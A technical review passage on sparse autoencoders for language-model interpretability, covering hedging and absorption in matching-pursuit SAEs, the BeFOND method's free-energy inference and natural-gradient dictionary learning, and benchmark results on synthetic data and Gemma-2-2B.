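| Effect of adding latents | Usually worse | Better |

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have this trade-off because their inner groups are narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two defects by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. Hedging added the children's directions to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracted them, so the two effects roughly cancelled. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked perfectly for all three.

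A Matryoshka MP-SAE would have the same trade-off, since its first group would be a narrow MP-SAE. The balancing trick might not work as well, because an MP-SAE has no separate encoder row where the two effects could cancel.

### Evidence from language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for signs of hedging in language-model SAEs by adding latents. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on 250 million more. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same additional tokens. If an old atom had mixed in a feature that later got its own latent, the atom should lose that component.

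For each old atom, they took the difference between its two final versions and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new atoms. They then subtracted the result for 64 random directions. The hedging degree is the average over all old atoms, and a positive value means more hedging than expected from random directions.

Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging degree was much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but it never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Changing the number of active latents between about 5 and 200 had a much smaller effect than changing the width.

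They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link stylesheets and other files. Hedging should mix more specific features into general latents like this one.

The decline with width is harder to interpret. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1 per cent. Hedging degree averages over all old atoms, most of which may be unrelated to the new ones, so it could fall with width even if the affected atoms were just as mixed. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because training tends to move both old and new atoms along directions in which activations vary a lot, so a small positive value in the widest SAE is weak evidence of hedging. *Feature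 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists the hedging paper as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

### One atom and any number of steps

Matching pursuit does not avoid hedging in the simplest case. For example, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal features of length 1. Feature 1 is present half the time. Feature 2 is present a quarter of the time, and only when feature 1 is. Both have strength 1 when present. The MP-SAE has one atom $d$ of length 1 and no offset, and it takes one step.

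The step gives the coefficient $d^\top x$ and leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (d^\top x)^2$. The average error is therefore

$$0.75 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the rates at which each feature occurs, and the other entries are the rates at which the features occur together. The error is smallest when $d$ is about $0.85f_1 + 0.53f_2$, the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue.

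| Atom | Squared error on $f_1$ | Squared error on $f_1 + f_2$ | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $0.85f_1 + 0.53f_2$ | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

Training on reconstruction error therefore pulls the atom away from feature 1, even if it starts there. With the rates from Chanin and colleagues' hierarchical experiment, the same calculation gives an atom whose similarity to feature 2 is 0.24 times its similarity to feature 1. This agrees with the ratio of one quarter they observed, although they used an ordinary one-pass SAE.

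More steps would not change the result, because after the first step the residual is orthogonal to the only atom, so the atom's score is zero. An ISTA encoder would converge to the same projection, shrunk by its penalty. Since $d^\top x$ is already the best coefficient for this atom, a better reconstruction would require changing the atom or adding another.

Mixing is more widespread without an offset. Two independent features present on 25 and 20 per cent of inputs still occur together on 5 per cent, and the best single atom is again about $0.85f_1 + 0.53f_2$. An offset equal to the average activation replaces the rates in $M$ with covariances, so independent features no longer mix. Features that rarely occur together then mix with a negative sign, as in the experiment with swapped rates. The hierarchical pair in the table would still mix.

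In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the one-pass SAEs with an offset and the MP-SAEs without one, so the MP-SAEs may have mixed features for a reason unrelated to how their latents compete.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can mix features even when it has a latent for each of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this happens when L0 is lower than the number of features usually present. They regard it as a version of hedging in which too few latents are active, rather than too few existing overall.

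Their smallest experiment used five orthogonal features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so an input contained two on average. Feature 0 was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all the features. The team then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The atoms for the other four features each picked up a component of feature 0, with the same sign as the correlation. They did not pick up components of one another.

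A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore favor the trained SAE, even though all its latents were mixtures of features.

One proof of hedging covers an encoder with tied weights, no biases and two latents, of which only one may fire. This encoder is identical to one step of matching pursuit. In the proof's example, feature 1 is present alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40 per cent. Atoms along the two features give an average squared error of 0.4, and tilting the first atom towards feature 2 lowers it to 0.15. The proof keeps the second atom fixed at feature 2. If it could move too, the atoms $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ would reduce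 the error to zero. Absorption gives this same dictionary, so hedging and absorption can lead to the same atoms when the features form a hierarchy and the limit on active latents is tight.

A second proof covers any number of orthogonal features and a TopK encoder with tied weights. It replaces the atom $f_i$ with

$$\frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. On inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ misses the top $k$, the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the features. On all other inputs, it rises by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller. A little mixing therefore always helps, and gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary.

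The argument also works for matching pursuit with $k$ steps. When the atoms are orthogonal, subtracting one leaves the scores of the others unchanged, so the encoder selects the same latents as TopK. With the slightly tilted atom, the subtractions affect the error only at order $\varepsilon^2$. Competition therefore does not protect against hedging here as long as the limit on steps forces the encoder to leave features out.

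### More steps or a stopping rule

The pressure to mix features in this proof disappears if the encoder can take enough steps to select every feature present. Taking as many steps as the average number of features isn't enough. In the experiment with 50 features, an encoder that always took 11 steps would still miss some whenever an input contained more than 11.

Stopping when the residual is small handles such inputs better. With orthogonal features and the correct dictionary, any feature this rule leaves out must be weaker than the threshold. Suppose $m_i = 5$ and the threshold is 1. Mixing in a missing feature then reduces the error by at most about $10\varepsilon$ on any input. A fixed limit on steps could leave out a feature of strength 5, and mixing that in would reduce the error by $50\varepsilon$. The maximum number of steps in SAELens would have to be high enough to avoid leaving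 out strong features in the same way.

Even without an incentive to mix features, training may not find the right atoms. As with absorption, a dictionary with a merged atom can reconstruct the inputs as well as the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that one-pass SAEs mixed features when L0 was too high, although many latents stayed correct.

Extra inference steps have to be available during training, because running a trained MP-SAE for more steps doesn't change its atoms. Starting training with too few may also do lasting damage. *Sparse but Wrong* reports an experiment that gradually moved L0 to the correct value of 11, then continued for another 5,000 training steps. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. If MP-SAEs behave similarly, it would be safer to start with many inference steps and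 reduce them.

A stopping rule is less useful when the SAE has too few latents. If feature 2 has no latent, subtracting feature 1 from $f_1 + f_2$ leaves a residual of length 1. If the threshold is below 1, the encoder continues with no correct latent left to select, and in a larger dictionary it activates an unrelated one. A higher threshold would avoid this but could leave out features that do have latents. The residual has the same length whether or not the remaining feature has a latent, so no single threshold works in both cases.

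Adjusting L0 only partly helps one-pass SAEs when latents are scarce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even then, the latents contained parts of the less common features.

For language models, the right L0 is uncertain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average overlap between pairs of atoms, which rises when many atoms mix in the same feature. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they put it at 200 to 250, roughly where sparse probing also worked best. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The overlap measure sometimes has a broad minimum, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The measure could also mislead in a comparison of MP-SAEs with one-pass SAEs, since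 *From Flat to Hierarchical* found more overlap in MP-SAE dictionaries generally.

*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* tested sparse probing on the same layer, and even the MP-SAE with about 265 active latents per token did worse than the one-pass SAEs. If the estimate also applies to MP-SAEs, too few active latents cannot explain their poor results.

### Indirect evidence about MP-SAEs

No one appears to have measured hedging directly in an iterative encoder. Zhang and colleagues report a "hedge score" for a one-pass SAE on Pythia-160m, equal to one minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The median over 50 families of related words was 0.014, which they took as a sign that hedging did not explain their results. But hedging changes both directions in roughly the same way, so a latent can mix features heavily and still have a low score.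 The score would always be zero for an MP-SAE, because its encoder and decoder use the same atoms.

In an indirect test in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations between features while holding L0 at 25. Variance explained rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose dead latents seem to have interfered, and F1 fell slightly. MP-SAEs followed the same pattern as most one-pass SAEs, which suggests that they also use correlations to improve reconstruction. But the effect on MCC was mixed, so the test does not show how much of the correlated features ended up in the MP-SAEs' atoms.

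Hedging could explain the low MCC of narrow MP-SAEs, but absorption would also lower it, as would atoms that drift towards whatever the encoder leaves in the residual.

In the rerun by Vafaii and colleagues, MP-SAEs had a higher MCC with one latent per feature than with a quarter as many latents. Reduced hedging could explain this improvement, but a larger dictionary also leaves less of each activation unexplained. The shortfall that remains with one latent per feature cannot come from a lack of latents.

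A high F1 with a lower similarity can be another sign of hedging. In the example with one atom, the mixed latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present, so its F1 is 1, but its similarity with the feature is only 0.85. A reader of the LessWrong post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* asked whether hedging could explain a similar combination of high F1 and much lower MCC in SAEs trained on synthetic data. The reply pointed out that those SAEs were deliberately too narrow.

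Narrow MP-SAEs have low F1 as well as low MCC, so mixing a child into its parent's atom cannot be their only problem. Mixing in a feature that sometimes occurs without the latent's main feature could lower both scores, because the latent might then fire when only the mixed-in feature is present.

Researchers could use synthetic data to separate these causes by checking which features each atom has mixed in. Hedging should mostly mix in features that lack a latent and often occur with the atom's main feature, whereas fitting the residual by chance should mostly mix in features whose directions happen to overlap with the atom. Hedging degree would also work for MP-SAEs, since calculating it requires only the atoms before and after adding latents.

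## Can competition work when inference and dictionary learning are designed together?

Absorption and hedging leave errors in the dictionary that a better encoder cannot remove after training. Vafaii and colleagues therefore derived the search for codes and the dictionary updates from a single objective. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder and, like ISTA, uses the dictionary itself to search for each input's code. Unlike ISTA and matching pursuit, it treats each latent as either on or off, and its dictionary updates compensate for how rarely a latent fires.

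BeFOND extends FOND (Free-energy Online Natural-gradient Dynamics), a theory of inference in brains and machines. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2025) bases FOND on natural gradients, online belief updating and iterative refinement. FOND learned its dictionary by backpropagating through every inference step, whereas BeFOND updates the dictionary directly from the finished codes.

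### On/off latents and the free energy

BeFOND models an activation $x$ as $Dz$ plus Gaussian noise, where each $z_i$ is 0 or 1. Latent $i$ has a prior probability $\pi_i$ of being on, independently of the others. Because an active latent always has the value 1, the length of its atom determines how much it contributes.

Computing the exact probability of each latent would mean summing over every combination of on and off, or $2^{16{,}384}$ combinations for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. BeFOND instead gives each latent a separate probability $q_i$ of being on and adjusts these probabilities to lower the free energy. With noise of variance 1, and leaving out constants, this is

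$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dq\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|d_i\|^2 q_i(1 - q_i) + \beta \sum_i \left[ q_i \log\frac{q_i}{\pi_i} + (1 - q_i)\log\frac{1 - q_i}{1 - \pi_i} \right].$$

The first term is the error of the average reconstruction. The second penalizes uncertainty. A latent with $q_i = 0.5$ contributes half its atom on average, but it is either on or off, so its actual contribution always differs from that average. The third term measures how far the probabilities have moved from the prior, weighted by $\beta$. For a latent with a prior probability of 0.01, setting $q_i = 1$ adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to this term when $\beta = 1$.

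With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed prior, the free energy equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior plus a constant, so lowering it brings the probabilities closer to the correct ones. They generally remain approximate, as in the rain and sprinkler example.

### What changes a latent's probability

BeFOND works with log-odds, $u_i = \log\frac{q_i}{1 - q_i}$, which change according to

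$$\dot{u} = D^\top x - D^\top D q - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{diag}(D^\top D) \odot (1 - 2q) - \beta\,(u - u_0),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $u_0$ holds the prior log-odds. The four terms have different effects:

- $D^\top x$ is the feedforward drive, the same projection onto each atom that a one-pass encoder with tied weights computes.
- $-D^\top D q$ is recurrent inhibition. Latents that are probably on push down those with overlapping atoms, through the Gram matrix.
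- The third term comes from the penalty for uncertainty. It pushes probabilities below one half down and those above one half up.
- The last term pulls the log-odds back towards the prior.

The first two terms together are $D^\top(x - Dq)$, the scores of the atoms on the residual. The second term also includes each latent's inhibition of itself, but part of the third cancels it. For a single latent, what remains is

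$$\dot{u}_i = g_i - \beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = d_i^\top\Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j d_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2.$$

The quantity $g_i$ is how much adding the whole atom would lower half the squared error, given what the other latents already explain. It is negative if the atom would overshoot enough to increase the error. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities settle where each latent's log-odds equal its prior log-odds plus $g_i$. A latent with a prior of 0.01 then needs a $g_i$ of more than 4.6 to be more likely on than off.

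The "natural gradient" in FOND's name affects how quickly this happens. An ordinary gradient step on the log-odds would multiply the right-hand side by $q_i(1 - q_i)$, which is about 0.001 for a latent with a 0.001 probability of being on, so latents that are almost certainly off would hardly respond to evidence. The natural gradient cancels this factor because it measures a step by how much it changes the probability distribution rather than the parameters.

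In practice, BeFOND resets its reference prior to the current log-odds after each update, so an input's own evidence replaces the original prior. In the main synthetic tests, BeFOND makes one update per reference, which adds $g_i/\beta$ to the log-odds. The pull towards the prior is then zero at every update, and $\beta$ only controls the step size. A latent whose gain stays positive will eventually switch on, however low its initial probability. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary Bayesian inference, because repeating one input adds no new evidence, and that a sparse initial prior need not keep the final code sparse. Unlike the original prior, the threshold $\frac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2$ does not fade over repeated updates.

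### The ambiguous input again

In the three-atom example, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$, both matching pursuit and ISTA explained the input $(1, 1)$ with latents 2 and 3, although it came from $d_1 + d_2$. Free coefficients allowed both explanations. With on/off latents and these atoms, only one code fits exactly:

| Latents on | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
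| 1 and 2 | $(1, 1)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | $(0.8, 1.6)$ | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | $(1.8, 0.6)$ | 0.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(1.8, 1.6)$ | 1 |

Knowing that features have a fixed strength therefore removes the ambiguity. But the prior probabilities favor latent 3 alone, because that code has one fewer active latent. If each latent has a prior probability of 0.1 of being active, the correct pair is the most probable code only when the noise standard deviation is below about 0.21.

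The search can still miss the correct pair, latents 1 and 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.1, latent 3 has the largest gain. With small steps and no pull towards the prior, it switches on first and inhibits the other two. The code then stays at latent 3 alone, because adding latent 1 or latent 2 would raise the error. Larger steps can avoid this. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, $\beta = 1$ and the moving prior, all three latents switch on at first, and inhibition leaves the correct pair after five updates. This outcome depends on the numbers chosen and is not guaranteed in general.

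Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with a fixed prior and $\beta = 1$, the search reaches the best set of separate probabilities if the atoms do not interact too strongly. Atoms of equal length meet this condition if they are shorter than twice the noise's standard deviation. Above a certain strength of interaction, the free energy can have several local minima, one for each competing explanation. In their main synthetic test, they steered atoms towards a length of 3.5, which exceeds the length limit if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

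An on/off latent also cannot scale its atom to match a feature's strength, as a free coefficient can. For the input $2d_3$, matching pursuit found the right answer in one step. With atoms of length 1, the on/off code with the lowest error switches on all three latents and has a squared error of 0.2. BeFOND can learn a longer atom if feature 3 usually has strength 2, but a single atom cannot fit a feature whose strength varies widely.

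### Equal learning speed for rare and common features

The dictionary learns from the finished probabilities. For a batch of inputs, the update is

$$\dot{D} = \eta\,\big(\langle x q^\top \rangle - D E\big)\,E_p^{-1}, \qquad E = \big\langle q q^\top + \text{diag}(q \odot (1 - q)) \big\rangle,$$

where angle brackets denote an average over the batch. The entries of $E$ give how often each latent is on and how often each pair is on together. $E_p$ is the same kind of matrix computed from the reference probabilities instead of the final ones. The bracket in the update is the ordinary gradient direction, and multiplying by $E_p^{-1}$ makes it a natural gradient.

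If an isolated latent is on for a fraction $\rho$ of inputs and its atom $d$ should be $d^*$, the ordinary gradient moves the atom in proportion to $\rho\,(d^* - d)$. Feature frequencies in SynthSAEBench range from 0.05 to 40 per cent of inputs, so the most frequent feature is learned 800 times as fast as the least frequent. Dividing the gradient by $\rho$ makes the two speeds equal.

Their Theorem 4.2 extends this to a whole dictionary. It holds the codes of a batch fixed, sets the noise variance to 1, and lets $D^*$ be the dictionary that fits those codes best. If $E_p = E$, then

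$$\begin{aligned} \text{ordinary gradient:} \quad & \dot{D} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)\,E, \\ \text{natural gradient:} \quad & \dot{D} = -\eta\,(D - D^*). \end{aligned}$$

With the natural gradient, every error in the dictionary shrinks at the same rate. With the ordinary gradient, the gap between the slowest and fastest directions is at least as large as the ratio of the most common latent's frequency to the rarest's. If that ratio is 800, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, partly corrects this imbalance by rescaling each parameter's gradient. In a simplified analysis with known codes, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam reduces the lower limit to the square root of the frequency ratio, or about 28 for a ratio of 800.

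The theorem's main assumption, $E_p = E$, holds only approximately in practice. The reference probabilities come from the previous inference step, so the two matrices should be close once the codes have almost settled, but training often stops inference after a few steps. The theorem also concerns speed, not accuracy. If inference assigns the wrong latents, the dictionary moves quickly towards the wrong $D^*$. A feature with a rate of 0.05 per cent appears about once in a batch of 2,048 inputs, so dividing by that rate also magnifies any noise or wrong codes in that one example.

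### Results on known features

In the overlap experiment, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, BeFOND's atoms had the highest MCC at every dimension. They scored 0.81 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.80 in 384, where features overlap about twice as much. JumpReLU, the best one-pass SAE in both cases, scored 0.74 and 0.71, and matching pursuit scored about 0.7 in both. BeFOND had no dead latents in any run. The team changed its learning rate and $\beta$ for different dimensions, which gives BeFOND an advantage if the other methods were not tuned similarly.

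Another baseline helps separate the effect of dictionary learning from that of inference. It also has on/off latents and finds a separate probability for each one by mean-field inference, which is iterative, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. Its MCC was about 0.72 in 384 dimensions and fell to 0.47 in 256, where about 1,650 of its latents were dead.

The table adds BeFOND and the mean-field baseline to the results with one latent for each of the 16,384 features. "Improved" marks the retrained one-pass SAEs. Rare features are the quarter that occur least often.

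| Method | MCC | F1 | F1 on rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |

All methods were trained on about 200 million activations. BeFOND's lead is largest in detection, where its F1 is 12 points higher than the next best. It activated about 36 latents per input, close to the target of 35 for matching pursuit and the improved Matryoshka SAE, so the lead does not come from using many more latents.

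The data suit BeFOND in one respect. The team did not scale a child feature's strength by its parent's, so each feature's strength stays closer to its typical value, which an on/off latent can match with the length of its atom. Running BeFOND on data with that scaling would show how much it depends on nearly constant strengths.

### Removing the inhibition

To test whether competition matters, Vafaii and colleagues trained versions of BeFOND with parts of the Gram matrix removed. One version had no interactions between latents. Another kept only suppressive interactions, between atoms that point in similar directions, and a third kept only excitatory ones, between atoms that point in partly opposite directions. In 256 dimensions, with one seed each, the results were:

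| Interactions between latents | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.281 |
| Excitatory only | 0.283 |
| Suppressive only | 0.686 |

A random dictionary would score about 0.25 here, so BeFOND learned almost nothing without suppression. With only excitation, nearly all of its latents turned on. Removing the interactions did more harm when features overlapped more, as expected if suppression works by resolving interference.

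This is the clearest evidence that explaining away can help an SAE learn its dictionary, because the versions shared their learning rates, values of $\beta$ and atom lengths. But it does not measure the advantage of competition over a good one-pass encoder. Without interactions, a latent's gain is $d_i^\top x - \frac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2$ at every step, so the encoder reduces to a one-pass encoder with tied weights and a threshold set by the atom's length. Ordinary one-pass SAEs, which can train their encoders and thresholds, scored between 0.49 and 0.58 in the same number of dimensions.

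A second set of ablations replaced natural gradients with ordinary ones. On the test with 16,384 latents, full BeFOND had an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Versions with an ordinary gradient for learning, or for both learning and inference, were still below 0.50 after 100,000 updates. Each version was tuned separately, so they also differ in $\beta$, learning rate and the limit on the prior. Adam is a tougher comparison than the ordinary gradient, and the mean-field baseline that used it finished at 0.78. A standard optimiser therefore removes most of the gap in this ablation, although BeFOND still ends well ahead.

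### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For language models, the team trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents. They first whitened the activations with a linear transformation that removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. They trained BatchTopK, Matryoshka and mean-field SAEs on the same whitened data. The comparison also includes the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens at these widths without this whitening.

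One test was single-latent sparse probing, with results averaged over 113 classification tasks. The Gemma Scope column gives the best public SAE of each width.

| Latents | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| 65k | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| 131k | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
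| 524k | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.774 |

BeFOND improves steadily with width, while the one-pass SAEs trained on the same data gain less than a point. At 16k, BeFOND's lead over them is no larger than the variation between seeds, but at 524k it is 1.5 points, several times that variation. Gemma Scope is slightly ahead of BeFOND at the two smaller widths.

With five latents per task, the differences nearly disappear. BeFOND scores 0.817 at 524k against 0.814 for BatchTopK, and BatchTopK is slightly ahead at 16k and 65k. So BeFOND's advantage in probing is that a single latent matches a concept better, which is closer to what people want from an SAE than a good combination of five.

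The other test uses a benchmark from *RAVEL* (2024), which measures whether an interpretability method can find and separate the attributes a language model associates with an entity. For example, a researcher might change the latents linked to a city's country so that the model places Paris in Japan. The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended. The isolation score measures how often other attributes, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two, so a method would not earn a high score by changing everything or nothing.

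| Latents | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.749 |
| 65k | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.749 |
| 131k | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| 524k | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.685 | 0.756 |

Here BeFOND leads at every width, by margins much larger than the variation between seeds. At a width of 524k, its cause score is 0.800 and its isolation score is 0.854, compared with 0.719 and 0.776 for BatchTopK. It therefore changes the target more reliably and disturbs other attributes less.

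When the team varied the number of inference steps from 1 to 40, probing accuracy peaked within the first few, whereas disentanglement generally kept improving. Running competition for many steps therefore seems unnecessary for finding a latent that signals a concept, but useful for getting the whole code right before changing it. Vafaii and colleagues note a similar split in Sun and colleagues' results, where ISTA refinement hardly changed the probing scores of BatchTopK SAEs but iterative inference generally raised intervention scores on Pythia-160M.

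The preprint's most striking claim is that BeFOND, at 524k latents, matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's 8 billion. However, the BatchTopK SAE reached practically the same accuracy with 50 million tokens, so much of the saving does not require BeFOND. The 524k Gemma Scope SAE is also a weak baseline, since the 131k one scores higher. The 524k SAE's scores rose with the number of active latents, and the densest version in the comparison used 227, while the BatchTopK SAE at that width had a target of 800. Computing the whitening also took 500 million tokens, which are not included in the 6 million.

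The team reports no L0 for BeFOND on Gemma, which matters because the other methods' scores depend on L0. They chose the better of two sparsity levels for each one-pass SAE on each test, so the comparison is not obviously unfair, but it does not show whether BeFOND's codes are equally sparse.

### Why does BeFOND gain where MP-SAEs lose?

Chanin found that MP-SAEs did worse than BatchTopK in sparse probing on a layer of Gemma, while BeFOND did slightly to moderately better than BatchTopK on the same layer. The two experiments used different widths, amounts of data and preprocessing, and Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND directly with matching pursuit only on synthetic data. Several differences between MP-SAEs and BeFOND could explain the different results.

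On/off latents make it harder for the encoder to fit what remains after it has explained the strong features. Matching pursuit can select any atom that overlaps slightly with the residual and give it a small coefficient. An on/off latent with an atom of length 4 switches on only if the residual extends more than 2 units along that atom. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random atoms has an overlap of about 0.13 with an unrelated residual, so the residual would have to be longer than about 15 to switch on any of them. Activations in the benchmark have an average length of 28, and little of that should remain once the encoder has explained the strong features. Avoiding these spurious activations would protect both the precision of the latents and the directions of their atoms.

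The mean-field baseline partly supports this explanation. On the test with one latent per feature, its F1 was higher than matching pursuit's (0.85 against 0.78), but its MCC was slightly lower. On/off latents with iterative competition may therefore improve detection without improving the dictionary. They are not enough on Gemma, where the mean-field SAE did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests at every width. No ablation tests BeFOND with free coefficients and its other parts unchanged.

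The prior's resistance to extra latents is a less convincing explanation, because the moving reference weakens that resistance. The team varied $\beta$ and the cap on the average initial prior in 72 training runs. Raising $\beta$ reduced the number of active latents, but setting it too high harmed recovery. Several of the looser caps made no difference, because the learned prior was already below them.

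BeFOND's inhibition is also revisable, as in ISTA. A latent that switches on too early can switch off as latents that better explain the input gain support, whereas the MP-SAE's encoder never lowers a coefficient it has set too high. The ablation of interactions shows that BeFOND needs suppression, but MP-SAE has suppression too, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of revision. That would require testing a version of BeFOND that selects latents greedily and never switches them off.

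The remaining candidate explanation for BeFOND's advantage is its learning rule, and the evidence for it is suggestive. The mean-field baseline shares BeFOND's on/off latents and iterative competition, yet it falls furthest behind BeFOND in F1 on rare features, where a slow learning rule should do most harm. A wide dictionary contains many rarely used latents, so learning all latents at equal speed would also explain why BeFOND gains most from extra width on Gemma. Besides the optimiser, however, the two methods differ in how they use the moving reference and how many inference steps they run, and the mean-field SAE skipped some training batches on Gemma to avoid unstable updates. Comparing BeFOND with a version that has identical inference but an Adam-trained dictionary would settle the question.

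This explanation would be consistent with the work of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who traced most of the SAEs' failures to dictionary learning. The two findings about BeFOND also depend on each other. The learning rule recovered nothing in 256 dimensions without suppression, because the codes were too poor. When suppression was combined with a standard optimiser, the results on Gemma were worse than those of a one-pass SAE.

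### Absorption and hedging in BeFOND

Vafaii and colleagues report no scores for absorption or hedging in the main text or appendix, but the model gives some reason to expect both problems.

Suppose a parent feature is present on 20 per cent of inputs and its child on 5 per cent, always together with the parent. With separate atoms, the two latents are on for 20 and 5 per cent of inputs. If the child's atom is replaced by a merged atom that represents both features, the merged latent is on for 5 per cent and the parent latent for only 15 per cent. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input equally well if the strengths are fixed. But when the prior matches how often each latent fires, the third term of the free energy averages 0.70 nats per input for the separate atoms and 0.62 for the merged ones. Absorption therefore lowers the free energy, for the same reason that it lowers a sparsity penalty.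 The moving reference may weaken this effect, since the initial prior counts less as inference continues.

The synthetic results suggest that absorption was not severe in that test. Of the 16,384 features, 2,688 have children. Even if these parents accounted for the entire gap between BeFOND's F1 of 0.97 and a perfect score, their average F1 would be about 0.82, which is too high for many parent latents to be regularly failing to fire. However, the test had a latent for every feature, and its features are far simpler than those of a language model.

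Hedging should persist almost unchanged. When an on/off latent's codes are certain and no other latent is involved, its best atom is the average of the inputs on which it fires. In the earlier example, feature 2 had no latent and was present on half the inputs that contained feature 1, so the atom for feature 1 would become $f_1 + 0.5f_2$. Its similarity to feature 1 would be 0.89, only a little better than the 0.85 for matching pursuit. BeFOND's MCC was lower with 4,096 latents (about 0.81) than when every feature had a latent (0.90), which is consistent with this kind of mixing.

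All these results come from an October 2026 preprint by the method's developers, and the language-model tests cover one layer of one model with whitened inputs. The co-authors include Chanin, who ran the critical tests of MP-SAEs, and Thomas Fel, who helped develop MP-SAE, so the comparison with matching pursuit is unlikely to rest on a careless implementation. The main comparison does not test whether BeFOND's advantage holds on unwhitened activations, where a few directions carry most of the variance.

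## What do iterative encoders cost in compute and training stability?

An iterative encoder compares its atoms with the residual at every step, so it needs many times the arithmetic of a one-pass encoder. Training adds more computation, because ordinary backpropagation must go back through all those steps.

### Counting the operations

Chanin's MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2b are a realistic size for estimating compute. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has about 32,000 atoms, taken here as 32,768. A one-pass encoder scores every atom once, which takes $2{,}304 \times 32{,}768$, or about 75 million, multiply-adds per token. Rebuilding the activation from 85 active latents adds only 0.2 million.

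Matching pursuit scores all the atoms before each selection, so 85 steps take about 6.4 billion multiply-adds. Running Gemma-2-2b up to layer 12 takes roughly one billion per token, so encoding the activation takes several times more arithmetic than producing it. A GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel, but each token's steps must run in sequence because every selection depends on the previous residual.

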